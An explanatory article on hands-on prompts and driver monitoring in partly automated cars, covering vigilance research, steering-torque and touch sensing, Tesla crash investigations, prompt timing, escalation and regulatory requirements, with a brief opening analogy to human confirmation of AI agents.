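# Hands-on prompts in driver-assistance systems, the devices that defeat them, and periodic human confirmation of AI agents

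## Why partly automated cars ask drivers to touch the wheel

A hands-on prompt, which drivers call a nag, is a recurring message in a partly automated car that the driver answers by turning the steering wheel slightly. The car steers itself for most of the journey, but the driver remains responsible for it and has to keep watching the road, so carmakers need some evidence that the driver is doing so. Force on the wheel is easy to measure, but drivers can easily apply it without looking up, and it is easy to fake. Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a person's behalf, have run into the same problem. An agent can stop at intervals for a human to confirm its work, but the human can confirm it without reading anything.

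### An ordinary highway drive

Suppose a driver joins a highway and switches on adaptive cruise control and lane centring together. The cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen, slows down behind a slower truck, and speeds up again when the truck has gone. Lane centring makes small, continual steering corrections. The driver may have nothing to do for forty minutes. SAE International, an engineering body, rates driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (fully self-driving). It places a system that steers and controls speed at the same time at Level 2, or partial automation.

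At Level 2, the driver still has to notice when lane markings vanish at roadworks or a fire engine is standing in the lane ahead, and steer or brake in time. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sums up the arrangement as "You Drive, You Monitor". *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, likewise requires a Level 2 driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning".

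Supervising a Level 2 system is hard because the driver cannot count on being warned when it fails. At Level 3, the system drives and the human may wait for a request to take over. A Level 2 system can drift towards a barrier without displaying a fault, because the software has not detected one, and then only the driver can notice the problem. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the form manufacturers file with NHTSA when they recall vehicles, Tesla says drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, pay attention to the road, and intervene whenever safety requires it.

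Under the car's manual, the driver is fully responsible for driving, but a court can still find the maker partly to blame for a crash. In 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million after finding its driver-assistance technology partly responsible for a fatal crash. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, cites the verdict as a possible precedent for later claims.

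### What Tesla sells, and under which names

Most of the evidence about hands-on prompts comes from Tesla's cars, and Tesla's frequent changes to its product names make that evidence confusing to read. Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 highway package. The basic version combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways.

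FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, is the more capable product. It changes lanes, makes turns, handles roundabouts and works on city streets. It is still a Level 2 system, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* confirmed in August 2026. On its US support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla instructs owners to remain attentive and "not become complacent." Osmonbekov writes that Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers about what the software could do.

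Every new Tesla came with basic Autopilot for nearly seven years, until January 2026, when Electrek (2026) reported that new cars would ship with only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. A buyer who wants the car to steer now has to subscribe to FSD (Supervised) for $99 a month; the option to buy it outright for $8,000 ended in mid-February, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). Owners who already had Autosteer keep it, Carscoops noted, so many older cars still run it. The change did not reach every market, and in August 2026 Tesla's Australian site still listed an Autopilot package below FSD (Supervised). *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that FSD (Supervised) has been called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since October, after Germany's transport ministry objected to the old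 name.

The number of drivers who supervise these systems is growing quickly. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD (Supervised) subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, and more than three quarters of its new cars in North America came with one. These figures are from *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Chinese report on the company's results by 苏 (2026). Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla promises to drop the supervision requirement in customers' cars in 2027. Until it does, subscribers must watch for the system's faults.

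### Watching for something that rarely happens

People are bad at prolonged monitoring. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces the research to 1943, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in single steps for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. Mackworth (1948) found in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* that their detection rate dropped by about 10 percent within half an hour and then kept falling more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

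Mackworth's volunteers did better with shorter watches, breaks and feedback on their performance, and a telephone call in mid-session improved their detection again for a while. The best argument for prompting drivers at all is that an interruption can revive attention. But the call was a rare event with a human voice on the line, which is not much like a message that a commuter has already cleared several hundred times.

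The rarity of targets strongly affects how often people miss them. In the screen-monitoring experiment in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants worked through 110-second blocks containing either sixteen targets or two. At the start, they missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. With practice, they got better at spotting frequent targets, and misses settled at about 17%. They got steadily worse at spotting rare targets, missing as many as 76% by the last block. With only two targets in a block, any single figure is rough, but the two trends ran in opposite directions over the whole session.

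Even in the rare condition, a target appeared about once a minute. A driver supervising a good Level 2 system can go far longer without needing to intervene, and the wait grows as the system improves. Tesla claims that version 15 of FSD, which reached early-access users in November 2026, needs 25 times fewer critical interventions than before, though Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gave no baseline. If the figure is right, the average gap between critical interventions has grown 25-fold. That makes the car safer per mile but probably leaves the driver less prepared to intervene when needed.

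The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this trap in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring the system and taking over in an emergency. The vigilance experiments had already shown that people cannot keep up monitoring for much more than half an hour when little happens, and the skills needed to take over fade without practice. Bainbridge also looked at a traditional remedy, which was to make operators keep a written log of the instrument readings so that they would have to look at them. It did not work reliably, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The hands-on prompt is open to the same objection, since drivers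 can touch the wheel without paying attention to the road.

Small studies on the road also suggest that drivers disengage as they get used to automation, as Mackworth and Bainbridge would lead one to expect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, followed ten drivers of a Volvo with a Level 2 system. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). A study of ten volunteers in one model of car cannot establish how large the effect is for drivers in general.

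### The vocabulary of a recurring check

An attention prompt is any recurring signal in a car for the driver to show that they are paying attention. A hands-on prompt is one that the driver answers by touching the steering wheel. Driver monitoring is the broader term for the sensors and software that infer from a driver's behaviour whether they are attentive.

All such monitoring uses something measurable as a proxy for something that is not. Steering torque, the turning force on the wheel, is taken as a sign of a hand on the wheel, the hand as a sign that the driver is awake, and wakefulness as a sign that the driver is watching the road. Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Even a driver who is watching the road may be unable to cope. Tesla has promoted FSD (Supervised) with a video of a 93-year-old owner, and Osmonbekov quotes a trial lawyer, Brian White, who objects that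 slow reactions, failing sight or memory problems make a person a poor backup for the software. A driver with all three problems could still tug the wheel when prompted.

Escalation is the sequence of stronger warnings that follows an unanswered prompt. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes one of the quicker examples. When a test driver in a Lexus looked away from the road and held a foam block in both hands, the car sounded a warning and displayed another after four seconds, then began an emergency slowdown after sixteen. The sequence may end in a lockout, which disables the automated feature for the rest of the trip. A suspension lasts longer and follows repeated failures.

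As drivers get used to a prompt, they habituate to it and learn its timing. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. The chime sounds, nothing bad ever follows, and the driver reacts later or not at all. Learned timing is knowing when a prompt will come and when it will escalate, and using the gap for something else. If a message appears once a minute and the chime follows ten seconds later, a driver who has learned this can read a phone for most of every minute and still answer each message before the chime. Learned timing is harder to detect than habituation because the car's records show every prompt answered on time, whereas habituation shows up as slow or missing answers.

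Railways faced these problems long before cars did, and they have used two devices. A dead-man switch requires the train driver to hold down a pedal or handle continuously, and it applies the brakes if the driver collapses and lets go. However, a slumped body or a heavy toolbox can also hold a pedal down. A periodic check turns on a light or buzzer at intervals and stops the train if the driver doesn't press a button in response. On many locomotives, any ordinary movement of the controls resets the timer, so a driver who is busy driving seldom hears the buzzer. Germany's Sifa system combines the two methods by requiring the driver to keep a pedal pressed but release it briefly about every thirty seconds.

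Both railway devices are fail-closed, which means a missing confirmation stops or limits the machine. This is easier on rails, where a stopped train is usually safe. A car that simply stops steering at highway speed because its driver seems to be asleep increases the danger, so a car's escalation has to end in a controlled slowdown.

The hands-on prompt falls between the two devices. According to Tesla's recall filing, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, much as a dead-man's handle must be held continuously. But the prompt checks for this only occasionally, so drivers can learn its timing and take their hands off the wheel between checks.

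### Main events, 2015 to 2026

- October 2015: Tesla releases Autopilot, including Autosteer, to owners of its Model S as a software update.
- June 2018: NHTSA sends a cease-and-desist letter to the seller of a steering-wheel weight that silences the hands-on prompt.
- May 2021: Tesla begins to use the cabin camera in some models to monitor drivers on Autopilot.
- August 2021: NHTSA opens an investigation into eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles.
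- December 2023: Tesla recalls about two million US cars to strengthen Autosteer's checks on drivers, without accepting the regulator's analysis.
- January 2026: Tesla drops Autosteer from the standard equipment of new cars.
- September 2026: A US congressman asks NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after footage of 43 drivers asleep at the wheel, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

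Eleven years after the first hands-on prompts in a Tesla, the congressman asked what a recurring check must establish about the person who answers it, and how one would know that it does. A designer has to settle that question before choosing a sensor or an interval between checks.

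## Choosing the signal: what steering torque can and cannot show

Electric power steering measures how hard the driver is turning the wheel and adds force from a motor. A car with power steering therefore already has a torque sensor, so a hands-on check based on torque is cheap, as *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023) points out. But the sensor only measures how much a rod in the steering column twists, and it takes several inferences to judge from that whether the driver is paying attention.

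### How a torque sensor detects a hand

The rod, called a torsion bar, joins the steering wheel to the rest of the steering gear. When the driver turns the wheel, the bar twists slightly. The sensor measures how far one end of the bar has turned relative to the other, and multiplying that angle by the bar's stiffness gives the torque.

Only a force that tends to turn the wheel will twist the bar. Suppose a hand presses down on the rim, 18 centimetres from the centre, with 5 newtons of force, about the weight of half a kilogram. At the three o'clock position, this produces 0.9 newton-metres of torque. At six o'clock, the same downward force points away from the centre and produces none. If two hands rest equally at nine and three, their torques cancel. The sensor may therefore miss a careful driver's grip if it is still and balanced. It does register a knee pushed sideways against the bottom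 of the rim, because the knee turns the wheel as a hand would.

Descriptions of Tesla's check differ. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, examined a 2015 Model S and wrote in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the weight of the driver's hands was enough to register. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied 2020 Model 3s and wrote in *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024) that the driver had to move the wheel. Both could be right, because the effect of a hand's weight depends on where the hand rests.

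The road also twists the bar. When a bump jerks its lower end, the steering wheel lags behind because of its own inertia, and the sensor registers torque even if nobody is touching the wheel. The measured torque equals the driver's torque minus the wheel's inertia multiplied by its angular acceleration. *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors* (Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that engineers at JTEKT, a Japanese maker of steering systems, built around this equation. In a parked car the inertia term is zero, and a held wheel was easy to tell from a free one. At 20 km/h on cobblestones, the disturbance from the road swamped the driver's contribution.

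Their remedy has three parts. A mathematical model of the wheel estimates the inertia term and removes it. A threshold set above the remaining error separates "hands on" from "hands off". A timer then delays the "hands off" result, because the torque from a driver who is steering passes through zero whenever the force changes direction. In demonstrations, the detector registered a hand within about a tenth of a second and its removal within two seconds, without errors. But the engineers defined "hands on" as a firm grip, and both demonstrations ran at 20 km/h, so they do not show how the detector would respond to a relaxed hand at highway speed.

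Raising the torque threshold makes the system less likely to mistake a rough road for a hand but more likely to miss a light touch. Moreillon and colleagues set it high because they considered it dangerous to register a hand that was not there. This choice leads to unnecessary prompts. False hands-off messages often occur when the driver is exerting little force, according to *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks*, so many prompts reach drivers whose hand is already on the wheel.

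In some cars, the driver has to turn the wheel hard enough to register but not so hard that it switches off the automation. A Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that it was hard to prove a hand was on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

This may discourage people from touching the wheel at all. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated cars. The Ford and Nissan systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, while Tesla's and General Motors' stop centring the car. The owners watched a video of a trailer weaving in the next lane and said what they would do. The likelihood of choosing to stay hands-off was 48% lower among Ford and Nissan owners than among Tesla and General Motors owners. These were answers to an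 online survey, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways. Even so, a designer who uses torque for the attention check should make sure the driver can answer it without turning off lane centring.

### Sensing touch instead of force

A capacitive sensor can detect a hand on the steering wheel even when the driver isn't pushing or pulling. A conductive element inside the rim holds a small electric charge, and a hand that touches the rim absorbs some of it. A chip detects the change in capacitance, as EE World explains, much as a phone's touchscreen detects a finger. Kudale and Zhou, in *Concepts for Steering Wheel Hands-off-detection*, describe this approach as widely adopted in current driver-assistance systems.

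Capacitive sensing also has faults. The sensing element adds cost, and its sensitivity varies around the rim. Moreillon and colleagues point out that at low sensitivity the sensor may need several fingers on the wheel, while at high sensitivity it may register a hand that is only near it. Gloves and moisture defeat most such sensors, according to All About Circuits. *Steering Wheel Grip Sensor*, a page in Kia's owner's manual, warns drivers not to modify the wheel cover, attach accessories to the rim or let metal objects such as tumblers touch it.

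Moreillon and colleagues also argue that torque is better evidence of control than touch, because touch shows only contact, whereas torque reflects the driver's steering. That is persuasive when the driver is steering. But in a Level 2 car the software steers, and the driver may have no reason to turn the wheel except to answer the prompt. The torque is then evidence that the driver noticed the prompt, which is much weaker evidence of control than a steering correction made in response to the road.

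### From a hand on the wheel to attention

Judging from steering torque that a driver is ready to intervene requires inferring that a hand is producing the torque, that a driver with a hand on the wheel is paying attention, and that an attentive driver is ready to act. A capacitive sensor makes only the first of these inferences more reliable.

Whether a hand on the wheel shows that a driver is paying attention was at issue in the NTSB's investigations of four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, three of which killed the driver. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Model S travelling at 74 mph hit a semitrailer that was turning across the highway. In January 2018, another Model S hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, at about 31 mph, and its driver survived (NTSB, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2019). Two months later, in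 Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (NTSB, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*). In March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph ran under a semitrailer that was crossing the road, much as in the Williston crash (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

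The hands-on times for Williston and Culver City come from the final investigations. Those for Mountain View and Delray Beach come from preliminary findings. KQED and CBS News' *NTSB* reported the Mountain View findings, and Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash* reported those for Delray Beach.

| Crash | Autopilot in use | Hands detected | Just before impact |
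|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | 37 min | 25 s in total | No driver input for 1 min 51 s |
| Culver City, 2018 | 29 min 4 s | 78 s in total | No hands detected for 3 min 41 s |
| Mountain View, 2018 | 18 min 55 s | 34 s of the last minute | No hands detected for 6 s |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | About 10 s | No total given | No hands detected for just under 8 s |

"Hands detected" here means that the sensor registered torque. News accounts often blurred the difference between registering torque and having hands on the wheel. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, for example, wrote that the Delray Beach driver's hands "weren't on the steering wheel", which a torque reading cannot establish. The Culver City driver told investigators that he had been touching the wheel with his hand resting on his knee, and that he usually held the bottom of the wheel lightly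 when using Autopilot. A hand in that position produces very little torque. If he was telling the truth, the sensor missed his hand for much of the journey. He was also having coffee and a bagel, and he never saw the fire truck.

At Williston, the driver answered the prompts. The car displayed its first visual warning seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but it never reached the second, louder chime. It detected torque seven times, for an average of less than four seconds each. The driver was compliant by the software's standard until the crash. The NTSB concluded that he was not attending to the driving task, though investigators could not establish why.

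The Mountain View crash is the clearest example of a driver having a hand on the wheel without paying attention. The sensor detected the driver's hands for more than half of the last minute, yet the NTSB found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The agency listed the car's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing cause.

At Delray Beach, by contrast, the driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before the impact, so a prompt that appears after a period of hands-off driving could hardly have helped. The NTSB still criticised Autopilot's design for allowing drivers to disengage from driving, and Tesla for letting them use the system on roads it was not designed for.

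These investigations show that a distracted driver can pass the check, but not how often this happens. The NTSB chose the cases because they were serious or instructive crashes, and attentive drivers who arrived safely may have left equally sparse torque records. The NTSB did not rely on a rate when it called torque a "poor surrogate means" of judging engagement in the Williston investigation. It reasoned that driving is a visual task and that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

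### The 2017 recommendation and the makers' replies

In September 2017, the NTSB asked six makers of Level 2 cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla) to develop ways to "more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert drivers when it was lacking. The recommendation, H-17-42, did not prescribe a camera or any other device, and it was not binding because the NTSB has no power to regulate carmakers.

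Five of the makers replied with descriptions of their systems and their efforts to prevent misuse. By August 2019, the NTSB had classed their responses as acceptable, though it kept the recommendation open. Tesla had not replied formally, though it had been in contact. In 2018, an NTSB spokesman said Tesla had made some improvements and was working on others, according to Transport Topics' *Driver Engagement Critical Issue for Cars That Steer Themselves*. Another spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that most recipients reply formally within 90 days, but Tesla still had not done so after more than two years. In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk to complain that the company had still not responded (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*).

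A maker could give the NTSB an acceptable reply without having solved the problem. In 2017, the NTSB listed models from Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo that also relied on torque, so Tesla's choice of signal was normal for the industry. Unlike those makers, Tesla failed to answer the board. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes monitoring a driver's interaction with the steering wheel as the predominant method, but an inadequate one.

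### How much an answered prompt tells you

A check's value as evidence depends on how much response rates differ between attentive and distracted drivers. Crash investigations cannot supply those rates, but assumed numbers show how the calculation works.

Suppose that 70% of drivers are attentive at the moment a prompt appears. Suppose also that 95% of attentive drivers answer it in time, and 90% of distracted ones do. The second figure is high because a distracted driver can notice a flashing message, tug the wheel and go back to a phone. Out of 1,000 drivers, 700 are attentive and 665 of them answer. The other 300 are distracted and 270 of them answer. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a driver who has answered is attentive is

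665 / (665 + 270) = 0.711.

The answer raises the probability that the driver is attentive from 70% to about 71%. If a weight on the wheel satisfies every prompt whether or not the driver is paying attention, the probability stays at 70%.

An unanswered prompt is more informative. With the same figures, 35 attentive and 30 distracted drivers fail to answer, so an unanswered prompt lowers the probability that the driver is attentive from 70% to about 54%. However, only 65 out of 1,000 prompts go unanswered.

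A long run of answers does not make up for the weakness of each one, because the answers are not independent. If they were, ten in a row would raise the probability of attention to about 80%. But a driver who has learned to tug the wheel without looking up can do it ten times in a row as easily as once, so the tenth answer adds almost no evidence.

By the same arithmetic, a check that 95% of attentive drivers pass can raise the probability of attention from 70% to 95% only if no more than about 12% of distracted drivers pass it. A more accurate torque sensor would not achieve this, because the distracted drivers in the example do have a hand on the wheel. The check has to require something that is difficult to do without looking at the road.

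The calculation covers only what the answer shows. A designer has to test separately whether the interruption revives the driver's attention.

### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Even if a car could establish beyond doubt that its driver was watching the road, it would still have to infer that the driver was ready to act. Victor and colleagues tested this inference in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018).

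The drivers supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead left the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. The Culver City driver had faced the same situation when the vehicle in front of him changed lanes three to four seconds before the crash.

Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes either. The researchers required some drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and let others take them off. The requirement did not make drivers steer earlier or prevent crashes.

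The paper's title gives the researchers' explanation, which is that these drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. Trust in the automation is an obvious possible cause. In *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a presentation from Volvo Cars, Ljung Aust (2020) compared how the 21 drivers who crashed and the 55 who did not had rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

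With 76 drivers, chance alone could move the crash share by about ten percentage points either way. People on a test track may also assume that the organisers will keep them safe, and some may have thought a garbage bag was not worth swerving for. But nobody crashed when a more automated system asked drivers to take over before the same event, so drivers were able to avoid the object once they knew that it was up to them.

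Designing a check for a driver who is watching the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake is harder than designing one for a distracted driver. A phone in the hand is visible, but the waiting driver looks just like one who is about to brake until it is too late. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

### The case for torque

Torque sensing still has advantages. It uses hardware the car already needs, so a maker can add the check to a cheap model or improve it with a software update. It also intrudes very little on privacy, because it measures forces on the steering column without taking pictures of the driver or passengers.

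Requiring drivers to touch the wheel also keeps a hand near it. In its *Letter on Concerns Exemptions Hands Off Driving Art 39 Procedure*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, urged the European Commission not to allow hands-off systems, arguing that scientists do not agree that they are safe. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, gives this caution some support. Drivers reacted to hazards significantly later when supervising a hands-off system than when driving themselves. However, the manual drivers were steering the car as well as holding the wheel, so the comparison cannot show how much of the delay a hands-on rule would remove.

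The Volvo test suggests it might remove little, and so does the Williston crash, where the driver had at least ten seconds to see the truck and respond. Moving a hand to the wheel takes a small fraction of that time. A hand already on the wheel helps most when the driver recognises the danger with a second or less to spare, for instance if the car suddenly veers towards a barrier.

Torque is therefore most useful for detecting a driver who has stopped responding. A person who has collapsed will usually miss several prompts in a row, and even a crude sensor can detect that unless something else is turning the wheel. The car needs a different signal, such as gaze direction from a camera, to determine whether a responsive driver is looking at the road.

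## Setting the interval, the escalation and the penalty

A car that waits longer before prompting, or strengthens its warnings more slowly, travels farther before a torque check exposes an unresponsive driver. The penalty for not responding affects whether the driver takes that risk again.

### Autopilot's four stages

Mueller and colleagues recorded the full sequence in 2020 Model 3s running software from 2021 and 2022. It begins silently, with a small icon of two grey hands on a steering wheel and a message telling the driver to apply a slight turning force. Both appear on the central touchscreen, the car's only display, and a blue light flashes at the top of the screen. If the driver does not respond, the hands turn red, the light flashes faster and the car sounds one short tone. Two short tones follow. Finally, large red hands appear in the middle of the screen, a continuous tone sounds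 and the car slows down. Autosteer is then unavailable for the rest of the drive.

The silent stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the single-tone stage up to about 10. The continuous tone followed the two short tones so quickly that the researchers timed them together. Three times, the car skipped the intermediate stages and went straight from the silent icon to the continuous tone. Tesla does not publish the rules for such jumps, but the timing varies with the driver's behaviour and the road.

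Drivers can stop the sequence by nudging the steering wheel or by rolling one of the small scroll wheels on it, which they did for 14% of the prompts. The scroll wheels also adjust the cruising speed, so rolling one is even weaker evidence than a nudge that the driver is ready to steer.

Autopilot was more lenient at first. The Williston driver, whose hands seldom registered on the torque sensor, received a visual warning only about every five minutes. The later Model 3 drivers received one about every three miles, or every 2.7 minutes at 70 mph, even though many of them had a hand on the wheel. Tesla had by then tightened the check twice, each time after a fatal crash. In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, its version 8 software began disabling Autosteer until the car was parked if the driver ignored three audible warnings within an hour. In June 2018, less than three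 months after the Mountain View crash, an update made the prompts more frequent, and owners who kept their hands off the wheel reported seeing one about every 30 seconds.

### What gets through between checks

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres per second, so it travels about 470 metres during a 15-second silent stage. If the single-tone stage also runs to its limit, the distance grows to about 780 metres. The longest sequence that Mueller and colleagues recorded lasted 37.9 seconds, in which a car at that speed would travel nearly 1.2 kilometres.

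These distances are measured from the first icon, so they leave out the gap before it, which also matters. Suppose a car makes an instantaneous check every *T* seconds, and a driver's attention lapses for *d* seconds, starting at a random moment. If *d* is shorter than *T*, the probability that the lapse overlaps a check is *d*/*T*. With a check every 30 seconds, a six-second lapse has a one-in-five chance of overlapping one. If a driver collapses, the next check comes *T*/2 seconds later on average.

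| Gap between checks | Checks per hour | Six-second lapses that overlap a check | Average wait after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 60 | 10% | 30 s |
| 30 s | 120 | 20% | 15 s |
| 10 s | 360 | 60% | 5 s |
| 6 s | 600 | 100% | 3 s |

In six seconds, a driver can read a text message while the car travels 188 metres at 113 km/h. To be sure of interrupting every such lapse, the car would have to prompt the driver every six seconds, or 600 times an hour, which nobody would tolerate. Short lapses call for a sensor that monitors the driver continuously and alerts the driver only when it detects inattention.

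The model also overstates how well the check works, because a real prompt gives the driver time to answer. If the silent stage lasts *g* seconds, a lapse leads to a tone only if it covers the whole stage, and the probability falls to (*d* − *g*)/*T*. With a 15-second silent stage and checks every 30 seconds, a 20-second lapse leads to a tone one time in six. A six-second lapse never does, because the driver looks up, sees the icon and nudges the wheel before the tone sounds.

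When a driver collapses, shortening the escalation can help more than prompting more often. With 30 seconds between prompts and 25 seconds of warnings before the final stages, the car travels an average of 1,250 metres from the collapse to the start of those stages. Cutting the gap between prompts to 10 seconds reduces this to about 940 metres but triples the number of prompts. Keeping the 30-second gap and halving the warning time reduces it to about 860 metres without adding any prompts for an attentive driver.

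### Short or long gaps, fixed or variable

Short gaps between prompts catch more lapses and leave drivers less time to use a phone, but they also make responding a habit. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that drivers trained to equate attention with nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. Longer gaps make drivers more likely to notice each prompt rather than answer it automatically, but leave them unsupervised for longer.

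A fixed interval between prompts is easy to explain in a manual and easy for a regulator to test, but drivers can learn it. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people developed an internal timer for attention reminders after fairly brief exposure. If prompts come every 30 seconds, a driver who has learned the timing can use a phone for about 25 seconds between them.

Random timing removes that safe period. Suppose prompts still come every 30 seconds on average, but the chance of one arriving in the next second is always the same, however recently the last one came. The probability of a prompt during 25 seconds of reading is then 1 − e^(−25/30), or about 57%, whenever the driver starts. But some prompts will come almost immediately after the previous one, which a driver may take for a fault.

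Random timing achieves little, however, if the silent stage stays long. A driver who looks up from a phone every ten seconds can answer even an unpredictable prompt within a 15-second silent stage. To discourage phone use, a designer has to shorten the time allowed for an answer as well as vary the gap between prompts.

### Silent icons, sounds and vibration

Many makers start with a silent icon because it doesn't annoy passengers and is unlikely to startle the driver into swerving. It works best for a driver who is already attentive, but a driver looking at a phone may miss it. People are more likely to respond when a warning combines several modes, such as a light with a sound or a vibrating seat.

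The Model 3's silent prompt is meant to keep drivers' attention on the road, but even when they notice the icon, it draws their attention away for a few seconds. Drivers spent 77% of the ten seconds before a silent prompt looking at the road, but only 56% of the time while it was showing. Glances at the touchscreen rose from 12% to 32%. A sound would not require drivers to look anywhere, although they might still check the screen to find out what it meant.

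A sensible compromise is to match the type of the first request to the lapse. If a camera shows the driver watching the road with both hands off the wheel, a visible request close to the line of sight may be enough. If the driver is looking down, the first request has to be audible or felt.

### Lockout or suspension

A lockout immediately follows the lapse, so the driver can connect the two. Losing Autosteer is a real penalty at the start of a six-hour drive but barely matters five minutes from home. If the lockout ends when the car restarts, the driver can also escape it easily by stopping at a rest area and restarting the car.

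Suspension is meant to deter drivers who will accept an occasional lockout in order to use a phone. Under the rules in Tesla's owner's manual after the 2023 recall, each lockout counts as a strike, and five strikes suspend the feature for about a week. In cars without a cabin camera, the limit is three. A driver who takes over voluntarily does not get a strike. The threat of suspension lasts beyond a single trip, but by the time a suspension takes effect, most of the lapses that led to it are long past. In a shared car, it can also take the feature away from a spouse who has done nothing wrong.

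Either penalty works only if drivers understand it. According to Mueller and colleagues, many owners misunderstand lockouts, including owners whose cars have them, and three of the four drivers locked out in their study tried to switch Autopilot back on.

Both penalties may also be unsafe, because they take steering assistance away from someone who has just shown poor attention, and a drowsy driver may be worse off without it. The car should therefore first slow down while continuing to steer, then hand over control once the driver responds, and only then refuse to switch the automation back on. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) requires this order.

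### What regulators and raters require

In Europe and many other countries, a car's steering assistance needs approval under United Nations regulations. Regulation 79, the older rule on steering equipment, allows 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. The lane-centring function must switch off within 30 seconds of the audible warning.

*UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) covers more capable Level 2 systems and is much stricter. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver's hands leave the wheel, it must issue a hands-on request within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away, it must issue a request to look back within 5 seconds. That request must combine a visual message with a sound or vibration unless the car can detect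 that the driver has seen the message. If the driver still does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop instead of just switching the system off.

IIHS instead sets its thresholds to rate cars for consumers, and a bad rating does not keep a car off the market. In its foam-block test, the driver looks down at the centre of the steering wheel while a colleague in the passenger seat watches the road. The table gives the latest permitted times if every stage runs to its limit, counted from when the driver's hands leave the wheel or eyes leave the road.

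| Requirement | First request | Stronger warning | Last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, hands off | 15 s | 30 s | Lane centring off by 60 s |
| Regulation 171, hands off, eyes on road | 10 s | 20 s | Stopping procedure by 30 s |
| Regulation 171, hands off, eyes not confirmed | 5 s | 15 s | Stopping procedure by 25 s |
| Regulation 171, eyes off road | 5 s | 8 s | Stopping procedure by 18 s |
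| Regulation 171 as amended, hands-free at 130 km/h, eyes off road | 3.5 s | 6.5 s | Stopping procedure by 16.5 s |
| IIHS, "good" reminders | 10 s, two modes | 20 s, third mode or slowdown | Slowdown by 35 s |
| IIHS, "acceptable" reminders | 15 s, two modes | 30 s, third mode or slowdown | Slowdown by 35 s |

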